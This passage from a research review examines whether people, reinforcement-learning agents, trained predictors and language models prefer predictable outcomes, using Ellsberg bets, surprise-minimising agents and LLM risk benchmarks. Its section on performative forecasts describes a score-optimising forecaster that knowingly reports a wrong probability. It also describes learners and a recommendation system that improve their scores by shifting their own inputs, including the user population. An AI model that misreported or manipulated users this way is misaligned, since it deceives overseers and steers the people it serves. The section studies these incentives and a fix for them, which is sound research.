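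If a question is pleasant enough to think about, people should like betting on it and be in no hurry to learn the answer. Golman and colleagues cite a study by Dan Lovallo and Daniel Kahneman in which people preferred later resolution for the gambles they were more willing to accept. But people facing possible electric shocks usually want to settle the matter all at once. These findings suggest that the wish to know sooner depends on what people are waiting for, rather than on a constant dislike of uncertainty.

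Golman and colleagues tested the part of the theory about bets in two experiments. The first was the baseball experiment mentioned earlier. At an arts festival in Pittsburgh, they gave 193 people $25 each to bet with and promised to pay one in five for real. Half could bet on which of two players for the local baseball team would get more hits over the next four weeks. The rest could bet on which would strike out more often, a failure that fans presumably don't enjoy thinking about. Each person decided how much to bet before a coin toss determined which player they would back.

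The coin toss gave people exactly a 50% chance of winning when they chose their stake, whatever they knew about the players. The bets had equal payoffs, known odds and 1 bit of outcome entropy, so neither ambiguity aversion nor a preference for predictability can explain why people bet an average of $17.43 on strikeouts and $2.39 more on hits. The evidence is fairly weak, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about $0.20 to $4.60. The experimenters had also expected a larger difference among keener fans but did not find one.

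The other experiment included unknown odds. Golman and colleagues asked 418 graduates of Carnegie Mellon University to rank bets on a virtual coin toss against bets on the next year's university rankings. One set of ranking bets was on which of two computer science programmes, both ranked second in the country, would do better, and the other was on which of two science departments, both ranked around 40th, would do worse. Participants were classed as ambiguity-averse if they preferred both sides of the coin toss to both bets on the rankings, and as ambiguity-seeking if they preferred the reverse.

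Most people were ambiguity-averse about both subjects. But 15.5% were more tolerant of unknown odds when the bet was about computer science, compared with 8.6% when it was about the lower-ranked departments. Of the 35 people who were ambiguity-averse about one subject and ambiguity-seeking about the other, 33 were ambiguity-seeking about computer science. This is good evidence that a person's attitude to unknown odds depends on the subject. But the experimenters had also told people that the lower-ranked departments were in danger of falling out of the top 50, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the subject and how much from the negative wording.

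If the theory is right, people who dislike unknown odds should often dislike unpredictable outcomes too, so finding both dislikes in the same person would not show that one causes the other.

### Asking people about themselves

We can test more directly whether the two preferences are correlated by measuring both in the same people. The Need for Closure Scale, which Donna Webster and Arie Kruglanski published in 1994, asks people how much they agree with statements about themselves. It seems ideal for this test because it has separate subscales for preference for predictability and discomfort with ambiguity.

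Neither subscale measures quite what its name suggests to a decision theorist. The predictability statements describe dislikes such as that of unpredictable situations or of people who may do something unexpected. The odds in such situations are usually unknown too, so someone who agrees might dislike a fair coin, an urn whose mix is undisclosed, or both. The ambiguity statements describe dislikes such as that of a remark that could mean several things. A person could find uncertainty about meaning irritating without minding the urn.

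The two scores tend to rise together, but this is weak evidence that people who are more averse to ambiguity also have a stronger preference for predictability. Because the statements are so broad, a general unease about uncertainty or a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items could raise both scores.

Psychologists have also disagreed about whether the scale measures a single trait. In 1997, Steven Neuberg and colleagues argued that it mixes at least two, a wish to reach decisions quickly and a liking for order and structure, and that a total score is therefore misleading. Kruglanski and colleagues defended the scale. The dispute was mainly about the decisiveness items, which Arne Roets and Alain Van Hiel later rewrote. Both subscales that matter here belong to the order and structure group, so settling the dispute would not show whether they are distinct from each other.

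Connecting the scale to Ellsberg's bet would require comparing people's scores with their choices between known and unknown odds. Ideally, the statements would also be more specific, so that people rate not knowing an urn's mix separately from not knowing which ball will come out.

### How reliable are the measures of ambiguity aversion?

Even with better questions, a comparison of this kind could not find a strong correlation if the ambiguity aversion measured from a person's choices changes from one week to the next.

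Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, tested three common measures. Of these, the matching probability suits this question best. It is the known chance of winning that a person finds as attractive as an unknown one. For instance, two forecasters might put the chance of winning $100 between 30% and 70%. The experimenters then adjust a known chance until the person is indifferent between the two. An answer below 50% suggests ambiguity aversion.

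Of the 366 people who completed the tasks online, 268 repeated them about nine days later. The correlation between their matching probabilities in the two sessions was only 0.20, below the 0.8 psychologists usually hope for. The sure payments they said they would accept in place of the uncertain bet had a correlation of 0.56. But sure payments also reflect risk aversion, and they correlated at 0.32 with a separate measure of it, so some of that stability may be unrelated to unknown odds. The remaining measure, a choice between a vague forecast and two conflicting ones, had a correlation of 0.26. It does not measure ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's sense, because the odds are unknown in both options.

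The different measures were also only weakly correlated with each other. In the first session, the correlation between matching probabilities and sure payments for the same vague forecast was 0.17.

Reliability seems to be low in other experiments too. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which 57% of people kept the same attitude to ambiguity over two months, compared with 85% for risk. Another found test–retest correlations of about 0.3 for ambiguity and 0.46 to 0.61 for risk. Participants in Zhu and colleagues' own experiment earned a flat fee whatever they chose, which may have made them less careful.

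A standard formula shows how much this matters:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose that a questionnaire about predictability has a reliability of 0.8 and that experimenters measure ambiguity aversion with a single matching probability, whose reliability is 0.2. Even a perfect relationship would then appear as a correlation of 0.4, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.12, and an experiment would need about 540 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If experimenters measured both preferences by single choices with a reliability of 0.2, the highest correlation they could expect would be 0.2. A weak correlation would therefore be very weak evidence that the two preferences are separate. The same caution applies to the lack of a link found between autistic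 traits and choices among card decks, since single gambling tasks are often unreliable too.

In another experiment by Zhu and colleagues, averaging seven matching probabilities for each person, with ranges from 10–90% to 40–60%, raised the test–retest correlation to 0.54. With the same questionnaire, a true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.20, which an experiment with about 200 people could detect.

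Averages across people are much more stable than individual scores. The mean matching probability was 45.0% in the first session and 44.3% nine days later, a difference well within chance. In both sessions, people on average treated a vague forecast centred on 50% as if it were a chance of about 45%, but the experimenters could hardly have predicted who would be most averse the second time.

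## Reinforcement-learning agents and trained predictors

Programmers can make an agent favour predictable outcomes by rewarding it for them. Several have done so, and their experiments show how such agents behave and what they give up in return. But because these agents were rewarded for favouring predictability, they provide little evidence about whether learned agents tend to favour it. Better evidence comes from agents whose training rewarded something else, such as money or accurate forecasts. There is less of this evidence, and the clearest concerns forecasters whose forecasts change what happens.

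### Rewarding familiar states

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses them, to collect more reward. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, introduced surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for being in states like those it has already visited. Training goes as follows:

1. The agent takes an action and observes the new state.
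2. It receives the reward log p(new state), where p is a probability distribution fitted to the states it has seen so far in the current episode (one run of the game or task).
3. It adds the new state to its record and refits p.
4. After a batch of episodes, a standard learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of this reward.

Suppose there are four possible states and the agent begins by counting each of them once. After three steps in one state, the fitted distribution p gives that state a probability of 4/7 and each of the others 1/7. The reward is the base-2 logarithm of the state's probability, so staying put gives a reward of −0.8 and moving gives −2.8. After ten steps in the same state, the rewards are −0.3 and −3.8, so the penalty for novelty has grown. The policy also takes p as an input, so the agent can plan for how its actions will change p and accept a surprise now to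 have fewer later.

Berseth and colleagues tested surprise-minimising agents in games and on simulated robots. In Tetris, blocks keep arriving, so a neglected board fills up with new patterns. The agent received no points for playing well, but it learned to clear rows and eventually stopped losing, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Two agents rewarded for novelty got worse over time because they built increasingly varied piles of blocks. The surprise-minimising agent also learned to dodge fireballs in the game Doom, and a simulated humanoid robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff.

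These successes depend on the choice of task. In these tasks, losing, falling over and getting hit all lead to unfamiliar states, so an agent that seeks familiar states will also survive. Berseth and colleagues deliberately chose such environments and expected the method to do poorly on most Atari games. In the haunted house task in *SMiRL*, the agent had to find a door to escape its pursuers, but it did not explore enough to reach the safe room until the experimenters added an exploration bonus.

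The agent's record also determines what counts as surprising. When Berseth and colleagues started the record with a picture of a chequered Tetris board, the agent built towards that pattern. The record acted like the preferred distribution in active inference.

A familiar state also differs from a predictable one. If a screen shows eight pictures in a fixed order, anyone who knows the order can predict the next picture perfectly, so its outcome entropy is 0 bits. But p does not depend on the order and gives each picture a probability of one-eighth, so the agent incurs a 3-bit penalty for variety at every step, even when it can predict the next picture.

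Berseth and colleagues found that adding a small amount of this reward to an ordinary one sped up learning in several games and reduced falls while a robot learned to walk. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) reports that energy use became steadier when this reward was added to an energy-management agent's reward with a weight of about 0.12.

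### Charging for what the agent could not foresee

Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, measure predictability in a way that takes order into account. Their agent maximises

expected task reward − k × entropy rate

where the entropy rate is the average entropy of the next state given the current one, and k is the charge per unit. The cycling screen has an entropy rate of zero. To estimate the charge, the agent learns a model that forecasts the next state from its current state and action. It then compares the forecasts with what happens and pays according to the logarithm of the squared error.

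They tested the agent in a driving simulator that rewarded speed and penalised collisions. The table compares it with an agent trained by the same basic algorithm without the charge. We calculated the last column by dividing the average reward by the average episode length.

| Highway agent | Average speed | Steps per episode | Reward per episode | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge for entropy | 5.62 | 24.4 | 18.9 | 0.77 |
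| k = 0.1 | 5.11 | 28.6 | 21.1 | 0.74 |
| k = 1 | 5.05 | 29.6 | 20.9 | 0.71 |

With k = 1, the agent slowed down and stopped overtaking. It earned about 9% less reward per step but more per episode, since its episodes lasted longer, presumably because it crashed less. But predictable driving isn't always cautious. On a roundabout, the agents kept up a high speed because the roundabout was the main source of unpredictability and driving fast let them leave it sooner.

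It is hard to tell exactly what this agent avoids. The model assumes that forecast errors follow a normal distribution, for which lower entropy means lower variance. A forecast can also be wrong either because the road is random or because the model hasn't learned it yet. Early in training, the agent's penalty therefore reflects incomplete learning as well as randomness, which could look like ambiguity aversion. The part due to incomplete learning should shrink as the model improves.

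Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, charge the agent for information instead. An encoder compresses each observation into a short code, and a model tries to predict that code from the previous code and action. The reward at each step is

task reward − λ × [log φ(code | observation) − log m(code | previous code, action)]

where φ is the encoder's probability for the code, m is the model's and λ is the price of information. If φ is ½ and m is ⅛, the agent pays for 2 bits. If the model had already given the code a probability of ½, the agent would pay nothing. It can therefore save by learning to predict better, by ignoring details, or by going where little unexpected happens.

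In two driving tasks, the agents with the tightest bit limits passed fewer cars and left longer gaps, since driving close to another car takes constant attention. In a simulated walking task with a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, the agent scored 3,562, while the best of the earlier compression methods scored 1,978. This comparison shows that the method uses its bits well, but it doesn't rule out that the limit lowered the agent's score. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that policies limited to few bits will often earn less reward on their training tasks, and that this is probably unavoidable.

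This agent avoids unpredictability only in details its encoder has to keep, so it differs from the other agents on the two $10 machines, one of which always prints a star and the other a random symbol. The symbol doesn't affect reward, so the encoder can leave it out of the code, and the agent is then indifferent between the machines.

### Learning first and avoiding noise later

An agent does badly if it always avoids surprise in environments it must explore, or always seeks surprise in very noisy ones. Some later methods switch between avoiding and seeking surprise. S-Adapt, published in 2024, chooses for each episode whether to reward or penalise surprise, while Mixture of Surprises trains both behaviours and alternates between them on a fixed schedule.

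Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, object that the agent's reward then changes even when the world does not. They propose a single reward, called PRIME:

information gain − λ × residual noise

The agent explores while there is something to learn. Once it knows the odds, only the noise penalty is left, so it prefers the less noisy option. With λ = 0.5, the value they used, an agent that knows the odds of both machines scores the star machine 0 and the random-symbol machine −1.5, which is a preference for predictability in the strict sense. But on a single draw from Ellsberg's urns, with every mix equally likely, the same agent prefers the urn with unknown odds, which scores 0.28 − 0.36 = −0.08, to the urn with known odds, which scores −0.5.

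The experiments compared PRIME with older methods on two small grids. In one, the agent catches butterflies that move at random, and in the other, it must find the exit of a maze that never changes. The maze figures are each method's best average over 20 consecutive episodes.

| What the agent was rewarded for | Butterflies caught per episode | Episodes reaching the maze exit, at best |
|---|---|---|
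| Nothing (random moves) | 2.29 | 0% |
| Familiar states (SMiRL) | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement between its own models | 1.72 | 100% |
| Novelty (random network distillation) | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| The task itself | 4.11 | 93% |

The surprise-minimising agent caught about a third fewer butterflies than the agent rewarded for catching them, and it almost never escaped the maze. The maze is static, so this agent can keep its surprise low by standing still, as it could in a dark room.

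The results support PRIME less strongly. The novelty-seeking agent also did well at both tasks. Furutanpey and Dustdar attribute this to the noise being about equally strong everywhere. PRIME's estimate of information gain was close to zero in practice, so its agent relied on a bonus for rarely tried actions. By the end of training, PRIME's agent reached the maze exit in only 4% of episodes. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected this, because an agent that has fully learned the maze has nothing more to learn from reaching the exit.

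### Agents that seek noise or variety

Researchers have more often rewarded agents for surprise than for avoiding it, because curious agents explore more. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes the simplest such reward as −log p(new state), where p is the agent's forecast. Its expected value is the entropy of the outcome, so the agent is rewarded as much for pure chance as for something it could learn.

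The standard example of an agent favoring unpredictable outcomes is the "noisy TV". In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. Each change brought a picture the agent could not predict, and the television greatly slowed its search for the goal. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that poor learning isn't always the cause of this behavior. In its example, an agent that already knows the odds of a random display keeps it running because the display continues to give a prediction reward.

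*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the problem to rewards that mix epistemic with aleatoric (aleatory) uncertainty. Such rewards may not fade as the agent gets to know its environment. A reward for learning progress avoids this by paying only for improvement:

log p(new state), after learning from it − log p(new state), before learning from it

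If the agent draws a red ball from an urn that could hold any mix, its predicted probability of red rises from ½ to ⅔, and it receives a reward of 0.42 bits. It receives no reward for drawing a red ball from the 50/50 urn, because its prediction does not change.

A surprise-seeking agent can even look ambiguity-averse. Suppose it watches many draws with replacement. The 50/50 urn gives 1 bit of surprise on every draw. The unknown urn also gives 1 bit on the first draw, but this falls to 0.92 bits on the second and towards an average of 0.72 as the agent learns the mix. The agent therefore chooses the 50/50 urn, whose draws remain unpredictable even though the odds are known.

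The maximum-occupancy principle, proposed by Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues, is another theory in which agents seek variety. The agent receives no external reward and acts to keep its future as varied as possible. Its value for a situation is the discounted future sum of

entropy of its own actions + β × entropy of the next state

With a positive β, the agent prefers noisy outcomes. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) set β to zero in their simulations, so the agent valued having many actions available and was neutral about noise.

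They compared the maximum-occupancy agent with an active-inference agent on a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. Each source was sometimes empty. Moving or waiting used one unit of energy, finding food restored 15, and an agent with no energy died. A dead agent has only one possible action, so its future entropy is zero. The maximum-occupancy agent therefore avoided starving even though it received no reward for staying alive. It wandered widely when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less.

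The active-inference agent had equal preferences for all states except starvation, but it mostly stayed around one food source, partly because of residual noise. At a food source, the agent could see for certain whether that source was full. From anywhere else, its observation of that source was as uninformative as a coin toss. Residual noise was therefore 1 bit at either source and 2 bits in the rest of the grid, so every step between the sources carried a penalty.

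Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also varied how consistently the active-inference agent followed its preferences. At the setting where the two agents lived about as long and acted about as randomly, the maximum-occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the food sources per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active-inference agent. The active-inference agent covered less of the grid than the maximum-occupancy agent at every setting. When it followed its preferences more consistently, it lived longer but stayed closer to one food source.

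The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from avoiding noise, because the cells with clear observations were also the cells with food. A cell with a clear view but no food would have separated the two motives. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also expect active-inference agents to explore more in a richer world, where uncertainty is spread over many things.

The next table applies these rewards to two choices, assuming that nothing else about the options matters to the agent. In the first, the agent knows the odds of both machines. In the second, it watches many draws from one urn, and every possible mix in the other, unknown urn is equally likely.

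| Agent | Star or random symbol | Known or unknown urn, many draws |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise-minimising (SMiRL) | Star | Unknown |
| Entropy-rate charge | Star | Unknown, once it has learned the mix |
| Robust predictable control | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| PRIME, as defined by its formula | Star | Unknown |
| Curiosity that rewards surprise | Random symbol | Known |
| Curiosity that rewards learning progress | Indifferent | Unknown, until it has learned the mix |
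| Maximum occupancy, β = 0 | Indifferent | Indifferent |

None of these agents prefers both the star and the known urn. Someone who ran only the urn test would conclude that the surprise-seeking agent preferred known odds and that the surprise-minimising agent preferred unknown ones.

### Attitudes that the reward did not ask for

Even an agent trained only to earn money can come to avoid variable options. For example, a standard learner might move its estimate of an option halfway towards each new payoff and always pick the option with the higher estimate. Suppose both estimates start at $10 and the learner tries the known bet ($0 or $20) before the sure $10. Its estimate for the bet is always below $20, so a single loss takes that estimate below $10. From then on, the learner always takes the sure $10, so it never corrects its low estimate of the bet, which pays just as much on average.

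Jerker Denrell and James March described this in 2001 as the "hot stove effect", after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. The learner avoids an option because of an unlucky sample and has no reason to collect more data, which can look like a strong preference for predictability. Occasionally trying options at random weakens the effect. An experimenter who finds that a trained agent avoids variable rewards should therefore check the agent's estimate of each option's average reward before calling this a preference.

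Agents can do better with meta-training, in which an agent with a memory practises on many related problems until it can adapt quickly to a new one. Such training tends to produce agents that act as if they combined the evidence with correct prior beliefs and then maximised expected reward. They are neutral about both risk and ambiguity, so a single bet on either of Ellsberg's urns is worth the same to them. If they may bet twice on the same urn, they prefer the unknown one, because the first ball gives them information about the second. If every mix is equally likely, they expect to win 1.17 bets out of two, compared with one for the known urn.

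Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-Optimality*, trained agents to be sensitive to risk or to ambiguity in simple decision problems by changing how the training process generated experience. Training can therefore produce an attitude to unknown odds without anyone writing a formula such as maxmin into the agent's choices. But the standard training procedure produces agents that are neutral to both risk and ambiguity.

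A trained attitude can also be hard to tell from a belief. Suppose that unknown urns won only 45% of the time during an agent's training, whichever colour it named. The agent would then turn down an unknown urn in a fair test, as an ambiguity-averse person would, but only because it expected to win less than half the time. Giving the agent enough experience with fair unknown urns can distinguish the two explanations, because a mistaken belief should fade with that experience and a real aversion should remain.

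Grau-Moya and colleagues trained agents to be sensitive to risk, meaning the spread and shape of the possible returns, so this sensitivity is not a preference for predictability.

### Forecasts that change the event

A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy has no direct stake in what happens. But if its forecast can influence the event, accuracy rewards it for making the event more predictable. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability that a new shop will survive its first year, and customers and lenders react to the announcement. Let both 0.5 and 0.9 be self-fulfilling, so that whichever number it announces becomes the true probability. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with survival counted as 1 and closure as 0. The expected squared errors are:

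- for 0.5: 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.25
- for 0.9: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

Both forecasts are honest, but 0.9 has the lower expected error, so a forecaster that optimizes only its score will announce it. Whether the shop survives doesn't matter to that score. If 0.1 were also self-fulfilling, its expected error would be 0.09 too, and the forecaster would be indifferent between 0.9 and 0.1, even though the shop would probably fail after a forecast of 0.1.

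The forecaster may even do better by announcing a number that it knows is wrong. If f(p) is the true probability after it announces p, then

expected squared error = (p − f(p))² + f(p) × (1 − f(p))

The squared term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and the other term measures how unpredictable the event remains. Suppose that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 0.6, with an expected error of 0.24. The expected error simplifies to 0.30 − 0.10p, so the best announcement is 1, which makes the true probability 0.8 and the expected error 0.20. The forecaster exaggerates because this reduces the event's unpredictability by more than it increases the squared term.

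Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues studied this problem in general in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023). A scoring rule is proper if honesty gives the best expected score when forecasts don't influence the outcome. They showed that when forecasts do influence it, the best-scoring report generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once the report is made. They also proved limits on the size of this difference, which was often more than 5 to 10 percentage points in their simulations.

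With two outcomes and a limit on the forecaster's influence, one can design a scoring rule under which the forecaster's best reports are as close as desired to self-fulfilling ones. This is impossible in general with three or more outcomes. Even a rule that made honest reports optimal would not determine which of several self-fulfilling forecasts the forecaster should choose.

These results describe what a score rewards, but a trained predictor may not learn to exploit the score. Suppose that an engineer repeatedly fits the predictor to the latest outcomes, treating them as fixed. In the example with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, a forecast of 0.2 leads to a true probability of 0.4, which becomes the next forecast. The forecasts then rise to 0.5, 0.55 and eventually 0.6. They don't continue towards 1, because the fitting process ignores the predictor's influence on outcomes. Similarly, where a forecast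 of 0.5 is self-fulfilling, a predictor that starts there stays there, although 0.9 would score better. A language model that learns from a fixed collection of text has no influence on that text.

The situation is different if training selects predictors by their results over time. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike (2020) tested whether learning systems change their own future inputs to improve their performance. A recommendation system might do this by changing what its users like, or by driving away users whose tastes are hard to predict.

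The training method matters when a predictor can make its next target easier to guess by giving a bad answer now. For example, the bad answer might add 1 to its squared error today but reduce tomorrow's expected squared error from 4 to 1. A method that corrects each answer separately will train the predictor not to give the bad answer, whereas a method that compares the total errors of many predictors and copies the best will favour a predictor that gives it.

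Krueger and colleagues built small tests in which a learner could do better only by influencing what came next. Learners sometimes exploited this influence when the researchers added an outer layer of meta-learning, which selected among learners by performance. Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning method, sometimes did so too. In a simulated recommendation system, strong meta-learners improved their scores by changing the population of users.

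This is the closest these experiments come to showing a learned preference for predictability, since nobody rewarded the learners for changing their inputs. But the preference depends on the score. A predictor that could improve its score by making users more varied would have the same incentive to do so. A learner would show a preference for predictability itself only if it kept choosing easily predicted targets when they no longer helped its score.

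Krueger and colleagues also removed the incentive in their tests by regularly moving learners between copies of the environment. A learner that makes the next target easier then helps whichever learner takes its place, so selection no longer favours this behaviour.

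## Language models given Ellsberg bets

Language models almost always choose the urn with known odds in Ellsberg's bets, and do so more consistently than people. When all the odds are known, several recent models give up little or no expected value for a certain payment. This pattern looks like ambiguity aversion without a preference for predictable outcomes, but a model could also choose the known urn because it is repeating a famous answer or breaking a tie.

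### The known urn, almost every time

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave urn bets to two sizes each of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 and two versions of Olmo3-7B, all openly available models. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Both paid the same prize, such as $30, for a red ball and nothing otherwise. The experimenters varied the prize and the wording, and randomized the order of the options.

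Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, compared with 60% of people in a similar choice from Parayre and Kahneman. Olmo3-7B Instruct mostly chose by the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem indifferent between the urns. We therefore can't infer its attitude to ambiguity from its answers.

The share of choices that favour the known urn measures how consistent a model's preference is, not how strong it is. It therefore does not by itself show that the models' aversion is far stronger than is typical of people, as Tak and colleagues describe it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, people on average treated a vague chance centred on 50% like a known chance of about 45%. A model with that modest attitude and no randomness in its choices would pick the known urn 100% of the time. Tak and colleagues also had each model produce its most likely next word at every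 step, which can make a model with only a slight preference choose the same urn every time.

Red was always the winning colour, so a model could also have preferred the known urn because it estimated that the unknown urn contained slightly less red. If it estimated 49% red, a bet paying $30 on the unknown urn would be worth $14.70 on average, against $15 for the known urn. Ellsberg's argument requires the same person to prefer the known urn whichever colour wins.

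Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, adapted the two questions in which Ellsberg compares the urns, first for a bet on red and then for a bet on black. They collected 100 responses from each of four older models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. All 400 responses were ambiguity-averse. Because the questions cover both colours, a belief that one colour is rarer can't explain this. 100 responses to one prompt are much less informative than the answers of 100 people, because they come from the same model reading the same words. They show that the model's answer to that prompt is stable, but little about how it would answer a different one.

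Neither experiment says anything about predictability, because the two urns have the same outcome entropy under symmetric beliefs.

### Making the models sad

Some human studies have found that sadness reduces ambiguity aversion. Tak and colleagues tried to reproduce this effect either by telling the model in the prompt to pretend to feel sad or by adding a vector associated with sadness to its internal activations while it generated its answer.

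The prompt made Qwen3-4B choose the known urn slightly more often, the opposite of the human result. The vector made Qwen3-4B choose the known urn less often, especially when the prize was large. It had a similar effect on the version of Olmo3-7B that reasons before answering. Qwen3-8B behaved erratically.

The vector's effect is hard to interpret because a model that has stopped following the task will also drift towards choosing each urn half the time. In gambles with known odds, strong steering made Qwen3-4B less sensitive to which option paid more on average, so some of its apparent neutrality about ambiguity may be confusion. However, the size of the prize continued to affect its urn choices as the steering became stronger, which is evidence against this explanation. Adding some bets in which one urn is obviously better would be a clearer check, because a model that had only become neutral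 about ambiguity would still choose the better urn.

### Sure amounts and gambles with known odds

None of these experiments varied predictability alone while the model knew the odds. The closest evidence comes from choices between a sure amount and a gamble, which differ in both predictability and variance.

Tak and colleagues offered sure amounts of $10 to $100 against gambles with a 30% to 70% chance of a prize. Each gamble's expected payoff was 5% to 15% above or below the sure amount. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble's expected payoff was higher. If the switch was equally sharp for the smallest gaps, the model would accept about 1 bit of entropy for an extra 50 cents of expected payoff. Since the model took gambles with higher expected payoffs, a general reluctance to gamble doesn't explain why it chose the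 known urn almost every time.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, again using only known odds. In their basic task, the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal chances, like the known bet in earlier sections but with tokens instead of dollars. Each model chose between this gamble and a sure amount, for eleven amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, 50 times each. The researchers used these choices to estimate the model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it values as much as the gamble.

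They also used dollar gambles with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times their average, from $5 or $15 up to $5 million or $15 million. The table shows the certainty equivalents in tokens and how far below the average payoff each model valued the dollar gambles.

| Model | Certainty equivalent, own tokens | Certainty equivalent, a person's tokens | Discount, $10 average | Discount, $10 million average |
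|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | About 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | Under 4% either way | Under 4% either way |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | Under 4% either way | Under 4% either way |

Mikaelson and colleagues count an estimate of 9.5 tokens as risk neutral, although the gamble is worth 10 on average. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so an estimate of 9.5 implies that the model chose the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but not over a sure 10. Four of these models therefore chose the predictable option for themselves when the expected payoffs were equal. Llama 4 Maverick's estimate of 10.44 implies that it chose the gamble in that case.

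This is the closest result in these experiments to a preference for predictability when the odds are known, and the preference is very weak. The four models would not give up even one token in ten to avoid one bit of entropy. Slight risk aversion would produce the same choice, as would a rule of taking the sure option when expected payoffs are equal.

The dollar gambles are evidence against the idea that models give up a fixed amount to avoid unpredictability. Each gamble has exactly 1 bit of outcome entropy, whatever the stakes, but Claude Opus 5 would give up about 50 cents to avoid the smallest and about $1.5 million to avoid the largest. The stakes grew by a factor of a million and the amount it would give up grew by a factor of three million, so the models were evidently responding to the amounts of money.

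Other research on models' risk attitudes would probably miss any preference for predictable outcomes. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) classes anyone who takes a sure $50 over a 50% chance of $100 as risk-averse, so it would count a preference for predictability as risk aversion. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fits many utility functions to models' choices and requires a function to predict those choices well before it is interpreted, but none of the functions it lists has a separate term for entropy.

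Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe three bets that would be more revealing, although they use them only to explain risk aversion. All three have known odds and an expected payoff of 4.5:

- a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1
- a coin toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001
- a one-in-a-million chance of winning about 5.5 million, and otherwise a loss of 1

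The two coin tosses have the same entropy, 1 bit, but very different variances. The lottery has almost no entropy, about 0.00002 bits, because it nearly always loses. An agent with an entropy penalty would like the lottery best and be indifferent between the coin tosses, while a risk-averse agent would choose the small coin toss.

### Calculation and ties

Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, while Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models were closer to risk neutrality. The findings differ partly because Bini and colleagues tested models released between 2022 and 2024. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests of OpenAI models, the certainty equivalent for the token gamble was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

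Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly solve these problems by calculating expected values. They support this with their finding that early models were closer to risk neutrality when they wrote out their reasoning or saw all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

This could also explain the urn choices. A bet on the known urn has an expected value of 25/50 × $30 = $15. The prompt gives no probability for the unknown urn, but a model that assumes red and black are equally likely gets $15 again. If it breaks ties in favour of whichever option sounds safer, it will choose the known urn every time, even if it would not pay anything extra for it. Neither urn experiment paid more for the unknown urn, so neither can distinguish this habit from a strong aversion to unknown odds.

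### Are these preferences at all?

Ellsberg's problem is so well known in decision theory that a large model's training text almost certainly contains many discussions of it. A model may therefore choose the known urn only because it has learned that people usually give that answer. Tak and colleagues raise a similar possibility for another famous experiment, the ultimatum game, in which people reject unfair offers of money.

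Bini and colleagues found indirect evidence that describing a bias to a model can make the model show it. For three questions about risk with known odds, they gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like ones rose by about 20%. The summary seems to have worked as an example to follow, despite the instruction. By contrast, asking the models to think of themselves as rational investors raised rational answers to preference questions by 4.3%.

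Neither urn experiment disguised the problem. Tak and colleagues changed the numbers and wording but kept two urns of coloured balls, labelled "known" and "unknown". The token gambles were better disguised, because tokens have no value outside the task and the model can't rely on what people usually do with money. But a choice between a sure amount and an even chance is just as familiar as the urn problem, and those tests included no unknown odds. Memorised answers remain a good explanation of the urn results until somebody gives models an unfamiliar problem with the same structure.

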